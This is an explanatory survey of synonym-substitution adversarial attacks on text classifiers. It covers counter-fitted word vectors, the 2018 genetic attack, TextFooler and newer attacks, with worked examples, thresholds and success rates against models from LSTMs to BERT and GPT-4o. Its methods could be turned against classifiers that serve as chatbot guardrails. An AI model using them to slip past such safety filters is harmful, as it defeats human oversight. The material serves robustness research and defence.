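# Synonym Substitution in Adversarial Attacks on Text: Word Vectors, Grammar and Search Cost

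## Adversarial text and the three tests a replacement word must pass

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong but a person still understands it the same way. In text, the usual target is a classifier, a model that sorts passages into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Companies also use classifiers as guardrails around chatbots, to catch answers that give financial advice or leak sensitive information. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, cite this use as a reason to look for weak points before deployment. The most common attack replaces words with near-synonyms.

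An altered text is adversarial when the change affects the model's answer but not the correct answer, and changing one word can be enough. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review that reads "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." A classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google, rated it negative. When an attack with unusually strict rules on meaning and grammar changed "film" to "films", the classifier rated it positive, though no reader would think the reviewer had enjoyed the film. If the attacker had changed "skip" to "see" instead, the classifier would also have switched to positive, but that would have been correct.

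### Why tiny changes everywhere do not work for text

Researchers worked out the idea on images first. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" could make a network misclassify a picture. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a cheap recipe for producing one. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input, which shows for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would make the error grow. Then every value moves by the same tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

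η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, J the error and η the change added to the image. In their demonstration ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

Such a small change works because an image has so many pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε in the direction that raises the output shifts the output by ε × m × n. With 150,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01 (made-up but reasonable figures), changing each input by 0.007 shifts the output by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 10.5.

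A word cannot be changed by 0.007 the way a pixel can. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, point out that readers can see every change to a text, and that words are discrete, so there is no gradient over the words themselves. They also reject turning each word into numbers, changing the numbers slightly and picking the nearest real word, because replacing every word with a neighbour without regard for syntax makes the sentence incoherent. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) adds that it is hard even to define the rule that a change to a text must obey. There is no agreed numerical measure of similarity in meaning that could be limited the way pixel changes are.

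An attacker on text therefore makes a few large, visible changes, and each of them has to survive inspection.

### Meaning, grammar and score

A replacement word must keep the meaning of the text, fit the grammar around it, and move the victim model (the model under attack) towards a wrong answer. Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a word will pass the others, as these swaps show. The first swap comes from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a software library for building attacks, and the rest come from the study with the "film" example.

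| Original | Changed | Meaning | Grammar | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect performance by the actor | Spotless performance by the actor | kept | fits | changed |
| a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride | a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike | lost | fits | changed |
| A grating, emaciated flick | A grates, lanky flick | roughly kept | broken | changed |
| a summer's day | a winter's day | lost | fits | not tried |

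The "motorbike" line shows how a list of synonyms can suggest a word that fits a different sense of the original, since a motorbike is a kind of ride in another sense of "ride". A swap can also pass the meaning and grammar tests but fail the score test. Replacing "sofa" with "couch" in a furniture review will most likely leave the classifier's answer unchanged, so the attacker has only produced a harmless paraphrase.

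Morris and colleagues also require that the text not look tampered with. In their example, an attack changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". The new phrase is grammatical and roughly keeps the meaning, but few people would write it.

The meaning test is a stand-in for checking that the correct label has not changed. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the label, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

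### Finding words that mean nearly the same

To propose replacements automatically, most attacks use word vectors to measure how similar two words are. A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word, built so that words used in similar ways have vectors that are close together. This method assumes that words found in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate this with plain counts from Wikipedia. For each word they count how often "pie", "data" and "computer" turn up nearby:

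- cherry: (442, 8, 2)
- digital: (5, 1683, 1670)
- information: (5, 3982, 3325)

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, multiply the matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

For "cherry" and "information", the products add up to 442×5 + 8×3982 + 2×3325 = 40,716. Dividing this by the product of the vectors' lengths, about 442 and 5,188, gives a cosine of 0.018. For "digital" and "information", the cosine is 0.996. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Without the division by length, common words would look similar to everything because they have large counts everywhere.

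The vectors that attacks use are learned from text instead of counted, and typically have between 50 and 1,000 entries, but the cosine works the same way. An attack finds a word's nearest neighbours by computing the cosine between its vector and that of every other word in the vocabulary, then keeping the words with the highest values. Some attacks keep a fixed number of neighbours, some keep everything within a set distance, and some apply both limits. The remaining words form the candidate set, the replacements the attack may consider.

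The arithmetic example also shows the method's weakness. "Digital" and "information" score 0.996 because they appear in similar contexts, but they are not synonyms. Antonyms also appear in similar contexts, and Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, list "fast" and "slow" among the pairs that end up as close neighbours. This is a serious problem for attacks on a sentiment classifier, since swapping a word for its opposite changes the correct answer. Many attacks therefore use counter-fitted vectors, which researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that handle pictures and text together, still takes as candidates all words whose counter-fitted vectors pass a cosine threshold.

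Even then, each word has only one vector, however many senses it has, so "mouse" has the same neighbours whether it means the rodent or the computer device. Exact synonyms are also very rare, so the meaning test is always a matter of degree. Jurafsky and Martin note that "water" and "H2O" are true of the same things, yet "H2O" would be out of place in a hiking guide.

Nearest neighbours also include other forms of the same word. In one widely used set of vectors, the closest word to "frog" is "frogs", ahead of "toad". A list of substitutes for "film" drawn from nearest neighbours would probably include "films".

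### Part of speech and agreement

A part of speech is a word's grammatical class, such as noun, verb, adjective or adverb. Attacks often replace only words in these four classes, as *SEP-Attack* (2026) does, because they carry most of the content, and leave words like "the" and "of" unchanged. Many also apply a part-of-speech filter, which rejects any candidate whose class differs from the original word's. The filter also removes some candidates with the wrong meaning. For example, if "ride" is a noun in the sentence, it rejects synonyms of the verb.

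What the filter leaves open is agreement, the matching of forms that grammar demands between words. English has less of it than many languages, but enough to trip an attack:

- Number: "the film is" but "the films are"; "a film" but never "a films". Verbs also change with the person, so "she does" but "they do".
- Tense: in "she watched it yesterday", a replacement for "watched" has to be in the past tense as well.
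- Verb form: after "can", "will" or "to", English wants the base form, as in "can't compare" and "to know".
- The article: "a" becomes "an" before a vowel sound, so replacing "good" in "a good film" with "excellent" gives "a excellent film".

Linguists would use "agreement" only for number and person, but every item on the list poses the same problem for an attacker, because the right form of a word depends on another word that the attack leaves unchanged.

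These errors are common in practice. Morris and colleagues ran a grammar checker over 3,115 texts from two well-known attacks, one of which, TextFooler, already had a part-of-speech filter. The checker flagged "a" or "an" before a plural 20 times before the attacks and 294 times afterwards. Flags for wrong verb forms after words like "can't" rose from 25 to 328. The attacked texts contain phrases such as "they does" and "i can't compares", which fluent writers rarely produce, so readers are likely to stumble over them.

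Replacing "film" with "films" kept the sentence grammatical because "the" works with both singular and plural nouns, and no verb in the sentence has to agree with the noun. In "the film is dull", the same swap would have broken the grammar unless "is" was also changed to "are".

### An attack in four parts

Morris and colleagues, in *TextAttack*, take attacks apart into four components, and much of the later literature follows them.

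The *goal* defines success. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one; with only two labels, the two goals are the same. The *candidate sets* supply the replacement words (the paper's broader term is "transformation", which also covers edits such as misspelling or deleting a word). The *constraints* are tests that a changed text must pass to count as valid, such as a matching part of speech or a minimum similarity to the original sentence. The *search method* decides which changed texts to try and in what order. Candidate sets and constraints together determine the search space, which *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines as all the changed texts that the allowed edits can produce and the constraints permit.

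TextFooler's goal is any wrong label, and it takes candidate words from neighbours among counter-fitted vectors. Each replacement must meet three constraints: its vector must be close to the original word's, it must be the same part of speech, and the whole sentence must remain similar, as measured by a separate model called a sentence encoder. TextFooler's greedy search ranks the words of the text by how much the victim model's score falls when each is removed, then works down the ranking and keeps the best swap at each step. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues has the same goal and candidate source, but its search method is quite different. Six of the 16 attacks in the TextAttack library take their candidates from counter-fitted vectors.

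Dividing an attack into these parts helps explain differences in results. If a new attack fools the model more often than an old one, the cause may be a better search or just looser constraints, and the attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a text that fools the model) does not show which. The three tests also depend on different parts of the attack. Meaning depends on the candidate sets and the constraints, grammar mostly on the constraints, and the score on the goal and the search. For the score, what the attacker can see is decisive.

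### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker has the model itself and can compute gradients, which measure how the model's error changes as each word's vector changes. Words themselves have no gradient, so the attacker uses the vector's gradient to estimate how much harm each swap would do, then picks from real words. One backward pass through the model is enough to rank all the swaps. Roth and colleagues observe that the estimate assumes the model is close to linear around the input, which is probably false in most cases, but that such searches usually succeed anyway.

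Black-box access means that the attacker can only send texts to the victim model and read its outputs. Each text sent is a query, and an attack's efficiency is usually measured by the number of queries it makes. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can see that a swap has lowered "positive" from 99% to 80%, keep it, and try further swaps. Alzantot and colleagues assume this kind of access, and so does TextFooler.

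If the model returns only its answer, the attacker learns something from a swap only when the label flips. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, consider this the realistic case, since most commercial services give no scores. They add that queries cost money and that sending many near-identical texts may expose the attacker. Their attack still works by synonym substitution, and their six victim models range from BERT to GPT-4o.

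An attacker can also prepare texts using substitute models and send only the finished texts to the victim model. *SEP-Attack* does this and succeeds if any of its texts fools the victim.

### Two meanings of "single-word", and two of "multiword"

The literature uses "single-word" for two different things. In word-for-word substitution, each edit exchanges one word for one word, but a text may receive many such edits. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on defending against these attacks, writes the set of possible texts as

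S_adv(x) = { ⟨w′₁, …, w′_N⟩ : w′ᵢ ∈ S(wᵢ) ∪ {wᵢ} }

where S(wᵢ) is the candidate set for the i-th word. Each of the N positions keeps its word or takes one from its own candidate set. All N words may change, and there are still N of them afterwards.

A single-change attack alters only one word in the text. Changing "film" to "films" is both a single-change attack and a word-for-word one. An example from Alzantot and colleagues is word-for-word but changes five words. In a review complaining of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", their attack replaced the three uses of "terrible" with "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". These edits changed the classifier's label from negative to positive.

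Attacks that are allowed to change many words often succeed by changing only one. Xu and colleagues found that TextFooler changed a single word in 49.2% of its successful attacks on a BERT classifier for film reviews, and in 17.0% for news articles. So a success with one changed word does not show that the attack was restricted to one.

"Multiword" is ambiguous too. Xu and colleagues use it for attacks that change several words, each replaced separately, but it could also describe phrase substitution, which replaces a run of words as a unit, possibly with a phrase of a different length. "Throw up" and "vomit" are synonyms, but word-for-word substitution can't turn one into the other because the number of words has to change. Phrase substitution could have helped with the horrific film review, where the attack changed "the one part I considered slightly funny" to "the one part I regarded slightly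 funny". "Regarded" is a verb in the right tense with nearly the right meaning, but it needs an "as" after it, which a word-for-word attack can't add.

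## The genetic attack of 2018 and its synonym-adjusted word vectors

The "horrific" film review came from an attack that Alzantot and colleagues built in 2018. The attack takes its replacement words from counter-fitted vectors and searches with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of altered texts and makes new ones from the best. Later attacks often used the same vectors with a different search method.

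### Why opposites end up as neighbours

GloVe, the set of word vectors that Alzantot and colleagues started from, comes from counts of which words appear near each other in a very large collection of text. People write about expensive hotels and inexpensive hotels in much the same words, so the two vectors come out very similar. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, show this with the nearest neighbours of three words, before and after the repair they propose:

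| Word | Nearest in GloVe | Nearest after counter-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

Two of the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe have the opposite meaning. Mrkšić and colleagues were working on dialogue systems, not attacks, and a program that finds restaurants must not treat a request for somewhere cheap as a request for somewhere expensive.

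The repaired lists are much better but still contain words that an attack could not use. "London" and "BBC" can't replace "British", and "afford" is a verb.

### Pushing and pulling the vectors

Counter-fitting adjusts trained word vectors instead of training new ones. It uses a list of antonym pairs, a list of synonym pairs, and a measure of distance between two vectors, d(v, w) = 1 − cos(v, w). This distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The procedure moves the vectors to minimize the sum of three penalties. Below, v is a word's original vector and v′ is its new one.

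- Antonym repel: Σ max(0, 1 − d(v′ᵤ, v′_w)), summed over the antonym pairs (u, w)
- Synonym attract: Σ max(0, d(v′ᵤ, v′_w) − 0), summed over the synonym pairs (u, w)
- Vector space preservation: Σ max(0, d(v′ᵢ, v′ⱼ) − d(vᵢ, vⱼ)), summed over every word i and each of its original neighbours j

The 1 in the antonym penalty is the distance at which the pushing stops. Once two antonyms are at right angles, their penalty is zero, so the procedure doesn't push them further toward opposite directions. The 0 in the synonym penalty means that the procedure pulls synonyms together until they point in exactly the same direction.

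The preservation cost protects what GloVe learned about words on neither list. It rises only when a word is further from one of its original neighbours, those within a distance of 0.2, than it was at the start. Without this cost, a listed word could move away from its unlisted neighbours. Mrkšić and colleagues give the three costs equal weight and make 20 passes over the data, which takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

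Suppose that before the first update, "expensive" is at (1, 0), its antonym "inexpensive" is at (0.8, 0.6) and its synonym "pricey" is at (0.6, −0.8). These numbers are invented, and real vectors have 300 entries. The cosine of "expensive" with "inexpensive" is 0.8 and with "pricey" is 0.6, so the antonym is the closer neighbour. The antonym penalty is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the synonym penalty is 0.4. The preservation penalty is zero because no word has moved yet.

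For vectors of length 1, the direction that raises cos(v, w) fastest is w − cos(v, w)·v, which is the part of w at right angles to v. For "expensive" this gives:

- towards "inexpensive": (0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6)
- towards "pricey": (0.6, −0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, −0.8)

The update moves "expensive" away from the antonym and towards the synonym. With a step size of 0.1, the new vector is

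(1, 0) − 0.1 × (0, 0.6) + 0.1 × (0, −0.8) = (1, −0.14)

The cosine with "inexpensive" has fallen from 0.80 to 0.71, and the cosine with "pricey" has risen from 0.60 to 0.71. If we rescale the vector to length 1 and take a second step of the same size, the cosines become 0.60 and 0.80, the reverse of their starting values. In a real run, the vectors for "inexpensive" and "pricey" would move as well.

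### What the dictionaries supply, and what they miss

The 31,828 synonym pairs come from the Paraphrase Database, a large collection of paraphrases that labels how the two sides of each pair relate. The 12,802 antonym pairs come from the same database and from WordNet, a dictionary-like resource with hand-marked synonyms and antonyms. The vocabulary is the 76,427 most frequent words in a collection of film and television subtitles.

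Mrkšić and colleagues tested the counter-fitted vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had ranked by similarity of meaning rather than association. The score is the rank correlation between the vectors' ordering of the pairs and the human ordering, where 1 means the same order. Counter-fitting raised GloVe's score from 0.41 to 0.58. It raised the score of Paragram, a set of vectors already trained on paraphrases, from 0.69 to 0.74, the highest reported at the time. An average human annotator scores 0.78 against the combined human ranking.

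Most of GloVe's gain comes from the antonyms. WordNet's antonyms alone raised its score to 0.52, compared with 0.46 for synonyms alone. This helps an attacker, because antonyms are the neighbours that most distort a sentence's meaning when used as substitutes.

Counter-fitting also corrected some pairs that were on neither list. "Happiness" and "luck" had been far too similar in the Paragram vectors, as had "sunrise" and "sunset", and counter-fitting fixed both pairs indirectly by moving other words. But "bride" and "groom" remained far too similar, as did "breakfast" and "dinner", so an attack could turn a complaint about breakfast into one about dinner.

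Counter-fitting also does not distinguish between a word's senses. It keeps one vector per word and treats two words as antonyms if any of their senses are opposed. "Light" is the opposite of "dark" in one sense and of "heavy" in another, so counter-fitting pushes its vector away from both, whichever sense a sentence uses.

It is also somewhat unclear which vectors people are using. Alzantot and colleagues describe counter-fitting GloVe, but the ready-made counter-fitted vectors in Mrkšić's code repository for the method are the Paragram ones that scored 0.74. The TextAttack library has a function named for counter-fitted GloVe vectors, but the file it loads is called "paragram". Anyone who reruns the 2018 attack with this library therefore probably gets better synonyms than the original paper's description implies.

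### Two ways to draw a line around a word

An attacker with a set of word vectors still has to decide which of a word's neighbours count as candidates. One common rule takes the k nearest neighbours. It always returns k words, so if k is 8 and a word has only two good synonyms, the other six candidates are poor ones.

The other rule takes every word within a radius δ:

S(w, δ) = { ŵ : ‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ δ }

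Here ‖ŵ − w‖ is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the two vectors. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) use this definition with δ = 0.5 in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method against Synonym Substitution based Text Attacks*. The size of the set now depends on the word. A common adjective may have dozens of candidates, but the attack cannot replace a word that has no neighbour within the radius δ.

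Alzantot and colleagues apply both limits, taking the eight nearest neighbours and then dropping any further away than 0.5. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) defines synonyms by the same two limits.

The word from which the attack measures distance also matters. Wang and colleagues compute each candidate set once, from the original word, to avoid what they call semantic drift. If an attack replaces a word and then picks the next substitute from the replacement's neighbours, each step can stay within the radius while the final word ends up well outside the radius of the original word.

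### How the attack changes one word

The basic move of the 2018 attack is a routine called Perturb, which takes a text and changes one word in it:

1. Pick a word at random. The chance of picking a word is proportional to the number of neighbours it has within the radius, so a word with eight neighbours comes up four times as often as a word with two. Common articles and prepositions are off limits.
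2. Find the word's eight nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors and drop those beyond 0.5.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text, score how well it fits there with a language model (a model of which word sequences are likely), and keep the best four.
4. Query the victim model with each of the four versions and keep the one that gives the highest probability to the label the attacker wants.

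Only the last step uses the victim model. The first three determine whether the result will read well. The attack has no part-of-speech filter, so it relies entirely on the language model to keep the text grammatical. TextAttack's version has no such filter either.

In some ways a language model works better than a part-of-speech filter, because it can give a low score to "a excellent film", which the filter would let through.

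But the attack uses the language model only to rank candidates, with no minimum score. If a word has four candidates or fewer, all of them pass, however badly they fit. If it has eight and all are wrong, the four highest-ranked still pass. Phrases like "the one part I regarded slightly funny" can get through this way.

The language model is also slow. TextAttack's documentation warns about this and recommends a faster variant of the attack.

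### Breeding altered texts

Applying Perturb once rarely changes the victim model's prediction on a long review, so the attack has to combine many edits. It starts by running Perturb 60 times on the original text to create a population of 60 slightly different versions. Each version's fitness is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's target label. If the model already predicts that label for the fittest version, the attack has succeeded and stops.

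Otherwise the attack builds a new generation of 60 texts. It copies the fittest text into it unchanged, so the best score cannot fall between generations. It produces each of the other 59 in three stages.

*Selection* draws two parents at random, with chances proportional to their fitness. A text to which the model assigns the target label with 30% probability is three times as likely to become a parent as one with 10%.

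*Crossover* builds a child by taking the word at each position from one of two parents with equal probability. The positions line up because every edit replaces one word with one word, so the parents have the same length. Suppose the only change in one parent is from "terrible" to "horrific", and the only change in the other is from "kids" to "youngsters". The child inherits both changes with probability ¼, exactly one with probability ½, and neither with probability ¼.

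*Mutation* runs Perturb on the child, which adds one new replacement.

Alzantot and colleagues abandon an attack after 20 generations, or if it has changed too many words. The word limit is 20% for film reviews and 25% for the shorter texts of their second task.

A population helps because the best first swap is not always part of the best combination. An attack that keeps only one text and always makes the swap that helps most at that moment cannot easily undo a bad early choice. The genetic attack keeps other versions of the text. But with four candidates to try per child, each generation needs up to 236 queries for mutation alone, and a full-length search can need about 5,000. When Morris and colleagues later compared the genetic search with a greedy search under equal constraints, it succeeded slightly more often but needed over 40 times as many queries.

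### Is 0.5 a distance or a squared distance?

The radius of 0.5 sets how close two word vectors must be for the attack to treat the words as synonyms, but researchers disagree about what the number means. Alzantot and colleagues call it a Euclidean distance, while Morris and colleagues, comparing the attack with a later one, give its threshold as a cosine similarity of 0.75.

For two vectors u and v of length 1, distance and cosine are tied together:

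‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u·v = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

If d is the distance, this gives cos(u, v) = 1 − d²/2. A distance of 0.5 then corresponds to a cosine of 0.875. The cosine is 0.75 only if 0.5 is the squared distance, d².

| Reading of 0.5 | Distance | Cosine | Angle between the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| distance | 0.50 | 0.875 | 29° |
| squared distance | 0.71 | 0.75 | 41° |

TextAttack's code shows where the figure of 0.75 fits. A comment in its version of the attack describes a maximum Euclidean distance of 0.5, but the line below it limits the squared distance instead. The attack that most people can now run therefore uses a looser limit than the one described in the paper and in Wang and colleagues' formula. Two attacks that both report a radius of 0.5 may use quite different candidate sets.

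The same identity would explain why Alzantot and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement in the 2018 paper when they tried cosine similarity in place of Euclidean distance. If their vectors had length 1, the two measures would have put the neighbours in the same order.

### Results on the models of 2018

Alzantot and colleagues attacked two models. The first, a small LSTM (a type of neural network that reads a text word by word), classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative and was right on 90% of the test reviews. The second classified sentence pairs from the SNLI collection by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. It added up the word vectors of each sentence and compared the sums, so it ignored word order, and it was right 83% of the time. The attacker could change only the second sentence of each pair and had to switch the model's answer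 from "implies" to "contradicts" or the reverse.

| | IMDB reviews | SNLI sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Texts attacked (all correctly classified before) | 1,000 | 500 |
| Attack success rate | 97% | 70% |
| Words changed, on average | 14.7% | 23% |
| Time per success, on one graphics card | 43.5 seconds | 5 seconds |

They also tried a greedy baseline on the reviews, which applies Perturb repeatedly to a single text. It succeeded on 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words. Both methods use the same candidates and the same language model, so the difference in results must come from the search.

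The SNLI sentences that the attack could change average nine words, so a limit of 25% allows only two replacements. The greedy baseline never succeeded under that limit. Alzantot and colleagues cut the reviews to 100 words, so changing 14.7% of the words can mean about 15 replacements, and a reader would almost certainly notice some of them.

The paper's altered texts vary in quality. "Quite honestly" became "utterly frankly", which is odd but understandable. "Holding up signs of protest" became "holding up signals of protest", which uses a synonym for the wrong sense of "sign". In a sentence pair, "A girl wearing a dress looks off a cliff" became "A girl wearing a skirt looks off a ravine". Neither replacement is a synonym, but the correct label doesn't change, because both versions contradict the pair's first sentence, which is about a girl in shorts fishing at a pond.

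Some of the successful attacks were also easy. Swapping "trite" for "petty" was enough to change the model's label for one review, but the model had given a probability of just 50.5% that the review was negative.

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to judge the sentiment of 100 altered reviews, to test whether the changes would also fool people. The volunteers gave the original sentiment in 92.3% of their answers. This supports the claim that the correct label had not changed, but there is no matching figure for unaltered reviews, so we cannot tell how many of the other 7.7% of answers the attack caused.

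The volunteers also compared 100 altered reviews with their originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), giving an average of 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues conclude that the perceived difference is small, which seems generous for a score just below the middle of the scale. Morris and colleagues object to asking about similarity, because people may call two texts similar when most of the words are the same, even if the meaning has changed. Their preferred question is whether the changes preserve the meaning.

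Alzantot and colleagues tried one defence, adding 1,000 altered reviews to the training data and retraining the model from scratch. The new model classified almost all of those 1,000 correctly but was no harder to attack on the test set. The researchers attributed this to the diversity of the attack's edits. The small number of altered reviews may also have contributed, as the training set already held 25,000 reviews.

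Small models of this kind were still vulnerable in 2022, when Yang and colleagues ran the genetic attack on two IMDB classifiers, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN). Accuracy fell from 89.1% to 1.6% for the LSTM and from 89.7% to 2.6% for the CNN. They then trained the same two types of model with an extra rule that pulls each word's vector in the victim model towards those of its synonyms, so that a swap changes the model's input less. Under attack, these models were still 79.2% and 81.4% accurate. But the defenders had taken their synonyms from counter-fitted GloVe vectors, using the same limits as the attack, eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5. The result therefore shows how well a defence can work when the defender knows the attacker's candidate sets in advance. An attacker who draws words from elsewhere might do better.

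### The same recipe in 2026

Genetic attacks on text are still appearing. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, which broadly follows the 2018 design. It has a population, crossover that takes each parent's replacements with a probability of one half, and mutation through counter-fitted vectors, which come from the misleadingly named TextAttack function.

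GAversary changes the genetic attack in three ways. First, each text in the initial population gets up to five replacements instead of one. Second, a text is stored as a list of changes, such as "position 2: apples", which saves memory and makes crossover simple. Third, the mutation step hides the chosen word, estimates a vector for the gap from up to four words on either side, and looks for the neighbours of that estimate. This is meant to find replacements that suit the context without a separate language model. GAversary has no part-of-speech filter and no limit on how far the meaning may change.

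Singh and colleagues compare GAversary with two earlier attacks. BAE uses BERT to fill the gap left by a hidden word, and A2T uses gradients to choose the words to attack and counter-fitted vectors to replace them. The table gives the victim model's accuracy in per cent, first on single sentences from film reviews and then on news articles.

| Victim model and texts | No attack | A2T | BAE | GAversary | Words changed by GAversary |
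|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, film | 76.8 | 44.3 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 21.4% |
| BERT, film | 84.2 | 59.8 | 36.5 | 19.5 | 20.7% |
| CNN, news | 91.6 | 82.2 | 73.9 | 56.9 | 13.1% |
| BERT, news | 95.1 | 82.9 | 81.6 | 73.2 | 12.3% |

In its best case, GAversary cut the CNN's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, overturning about 92% of the model's correct answers. Against BERT on news articles, it overturned 23%. BERT dates from 2018, so we can infer little about current models from a new attack on it.

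GAversary also changes nearly twice as many words as BAE and A2T. On the CNN with film sentences, BAE changed 12.9% of the words and A2T 13.7%. GAversary has no constraint on meaning or part of speech, so its lead may not come from the genetic search alone. Singh and colleagues recommend it for stress tests in which exposing weaknesses matters more than realistic text.

Some of the substitutions in the paper's printed examples introduce errors. "Figures from the real-life story to portray themselves" became "numerals from the real-life story to describes themselves". "Numerals" is a synonym for the wrong sense of "figures", an error that looking at the context should have prevented, and "to describes" is ungrammatical. The attack also changed "over the screen" to "over per screen", although its design excludes words like "the" from replacement. Other swaps are good, such as "the ultimate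 frontier" for "the final frontier" and "nebulous" for "unclear".

Counter-fitted vectors have also spread to attacks on models that match pictures with captions. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) alters the picture and one word of the caption. It tries every candidate for every word on a substitute model and keeps the version that this model scores as least similar to the picture. Earlier attacks of this type got their candidates from a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from its context. The paper makes the familiar objection that if the verb in "I love you" is hidden, the model may well predict "hate", because both verbs fit the context.

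The attack uses the counter-fitted vectors of 2016, and its success rate dropped when the researchers removed them. It uses a masked model only for words that have no counter-fitted vector. However, its threshold is a cosine of 0.4, an angle of 66°, compared with 41° under the looser reading of the 2018 attack. It also sets no limit on the number of candidates, so many of the words it considers are probably only distantly related to the original.

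## TextFooler and the same-part-of-speech rule

The genetic attack relied on a language model to keep its substitutions grammatical and could need thousands of queries per text. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) proposed TextFooler, a much simpler attack that works through a text's words in order of importance and is meant to keep each word's part of speech.

### One sentence from ranking to final text

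One of the paper's examples is a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", which changed an LSTM classifier's label from negative to positive. The paper gives only the original and altered sentences, so the scores below are invented to illustrate the steps.

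The attack starts by measuring the importance of each word. It deletes the word, queries the victim model with what is left, and records how far the score of the correct label has fallen:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

Here X is the text, X∖w is the text without the word w, Y is the correct label, and F_Y is the model's score for that label. Suppose the model's score for "negative" is 92% on the full review.

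| Word deleted | Score for "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| contrived | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| totally | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| situations | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| are | 0.90 | 0.02 |

If deleting a word changes the model's answer to another label Ȳ, the formula adds the amount that label gained:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Ȳ(X∖w) − F_Ȳ(X)]

With only two labels, this extra term never changes the order of the words. A deletion that flips the answer takes the correct label below 50%, so it lowers that label's score more than any deletion that leaves it above 50%. With three or more labels, the term can change the order. Suppose the correct label scores 45% and the others score 40% and 15%, and deleting one word changes these scores to 40%, 45% and 15%. The correct label loses only 5 points, but the answer changes, so the word's importance is 10 points instead of 5. The word then ranks above one whose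 deletion lowers the correct label's score by 8 points without changing the answer.

Next, the attack removes stop words from the ranking. These are very common words such as "the", "when" and "none", and leaving them unchanged helps keep the sentence grammatical. In the example, this step removes "the", "in", "are" and "from", leaving eight of the 12 words.

The attack then takes the top word, "contrived", and collects up to 50 of its nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors with a cosine similarity above a threshold. It discards neighbours with a different part of speech. It replaces "contrived" with each remaining candidate and compares the new sentence with the old one using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into one vector. If the two vectors are not close enough, it discards the candidate.

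The attack queries the victim model once for each surviving candidate. Suppose none changes the model's answer, but "engineered" lowers the score for "negative" the most, to 0.71. The attack keeps "engineered" and moves on to "totally". Replacing that with "fully" lowers the score to 0.58. If no candidate for a word lowers the score, the attack leaves that word unchanged.

When the attack reaches "situations", suppose that substituting "circumstances" lowers the score to 0.47 and substituting "scenarios" lowers it to 0.41. Both make the model answer "positive", so the selection rule changes. The attack now picks the successful candidate whose sentence is most similar to the original, which can be "circumstances" even though "scenarios" lowers the score more. Then it stops. If it had reached the end of the ranking without success, the attack would have failed, because it never returns to a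 word.

This is one of the better results. "Engineered" is a weaker complaint than "contrived", but saying that a film's characters are "fully estranged from reality" is still clearly negative. However, the attack changed three of the 12 words, a quarter of the sentence.

### Where the code departs from the paper

The TextFooler paper gives the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement as 0.7, but Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5. According to a comment in TextAttack's version of the attack, the released code and some tests show that the figure is 0.5. Morris also led the work on TextAttack, so the two sources are not independent. But the comment refers to the released code itself, so 0.5 is very probably the threshold behind the published results.

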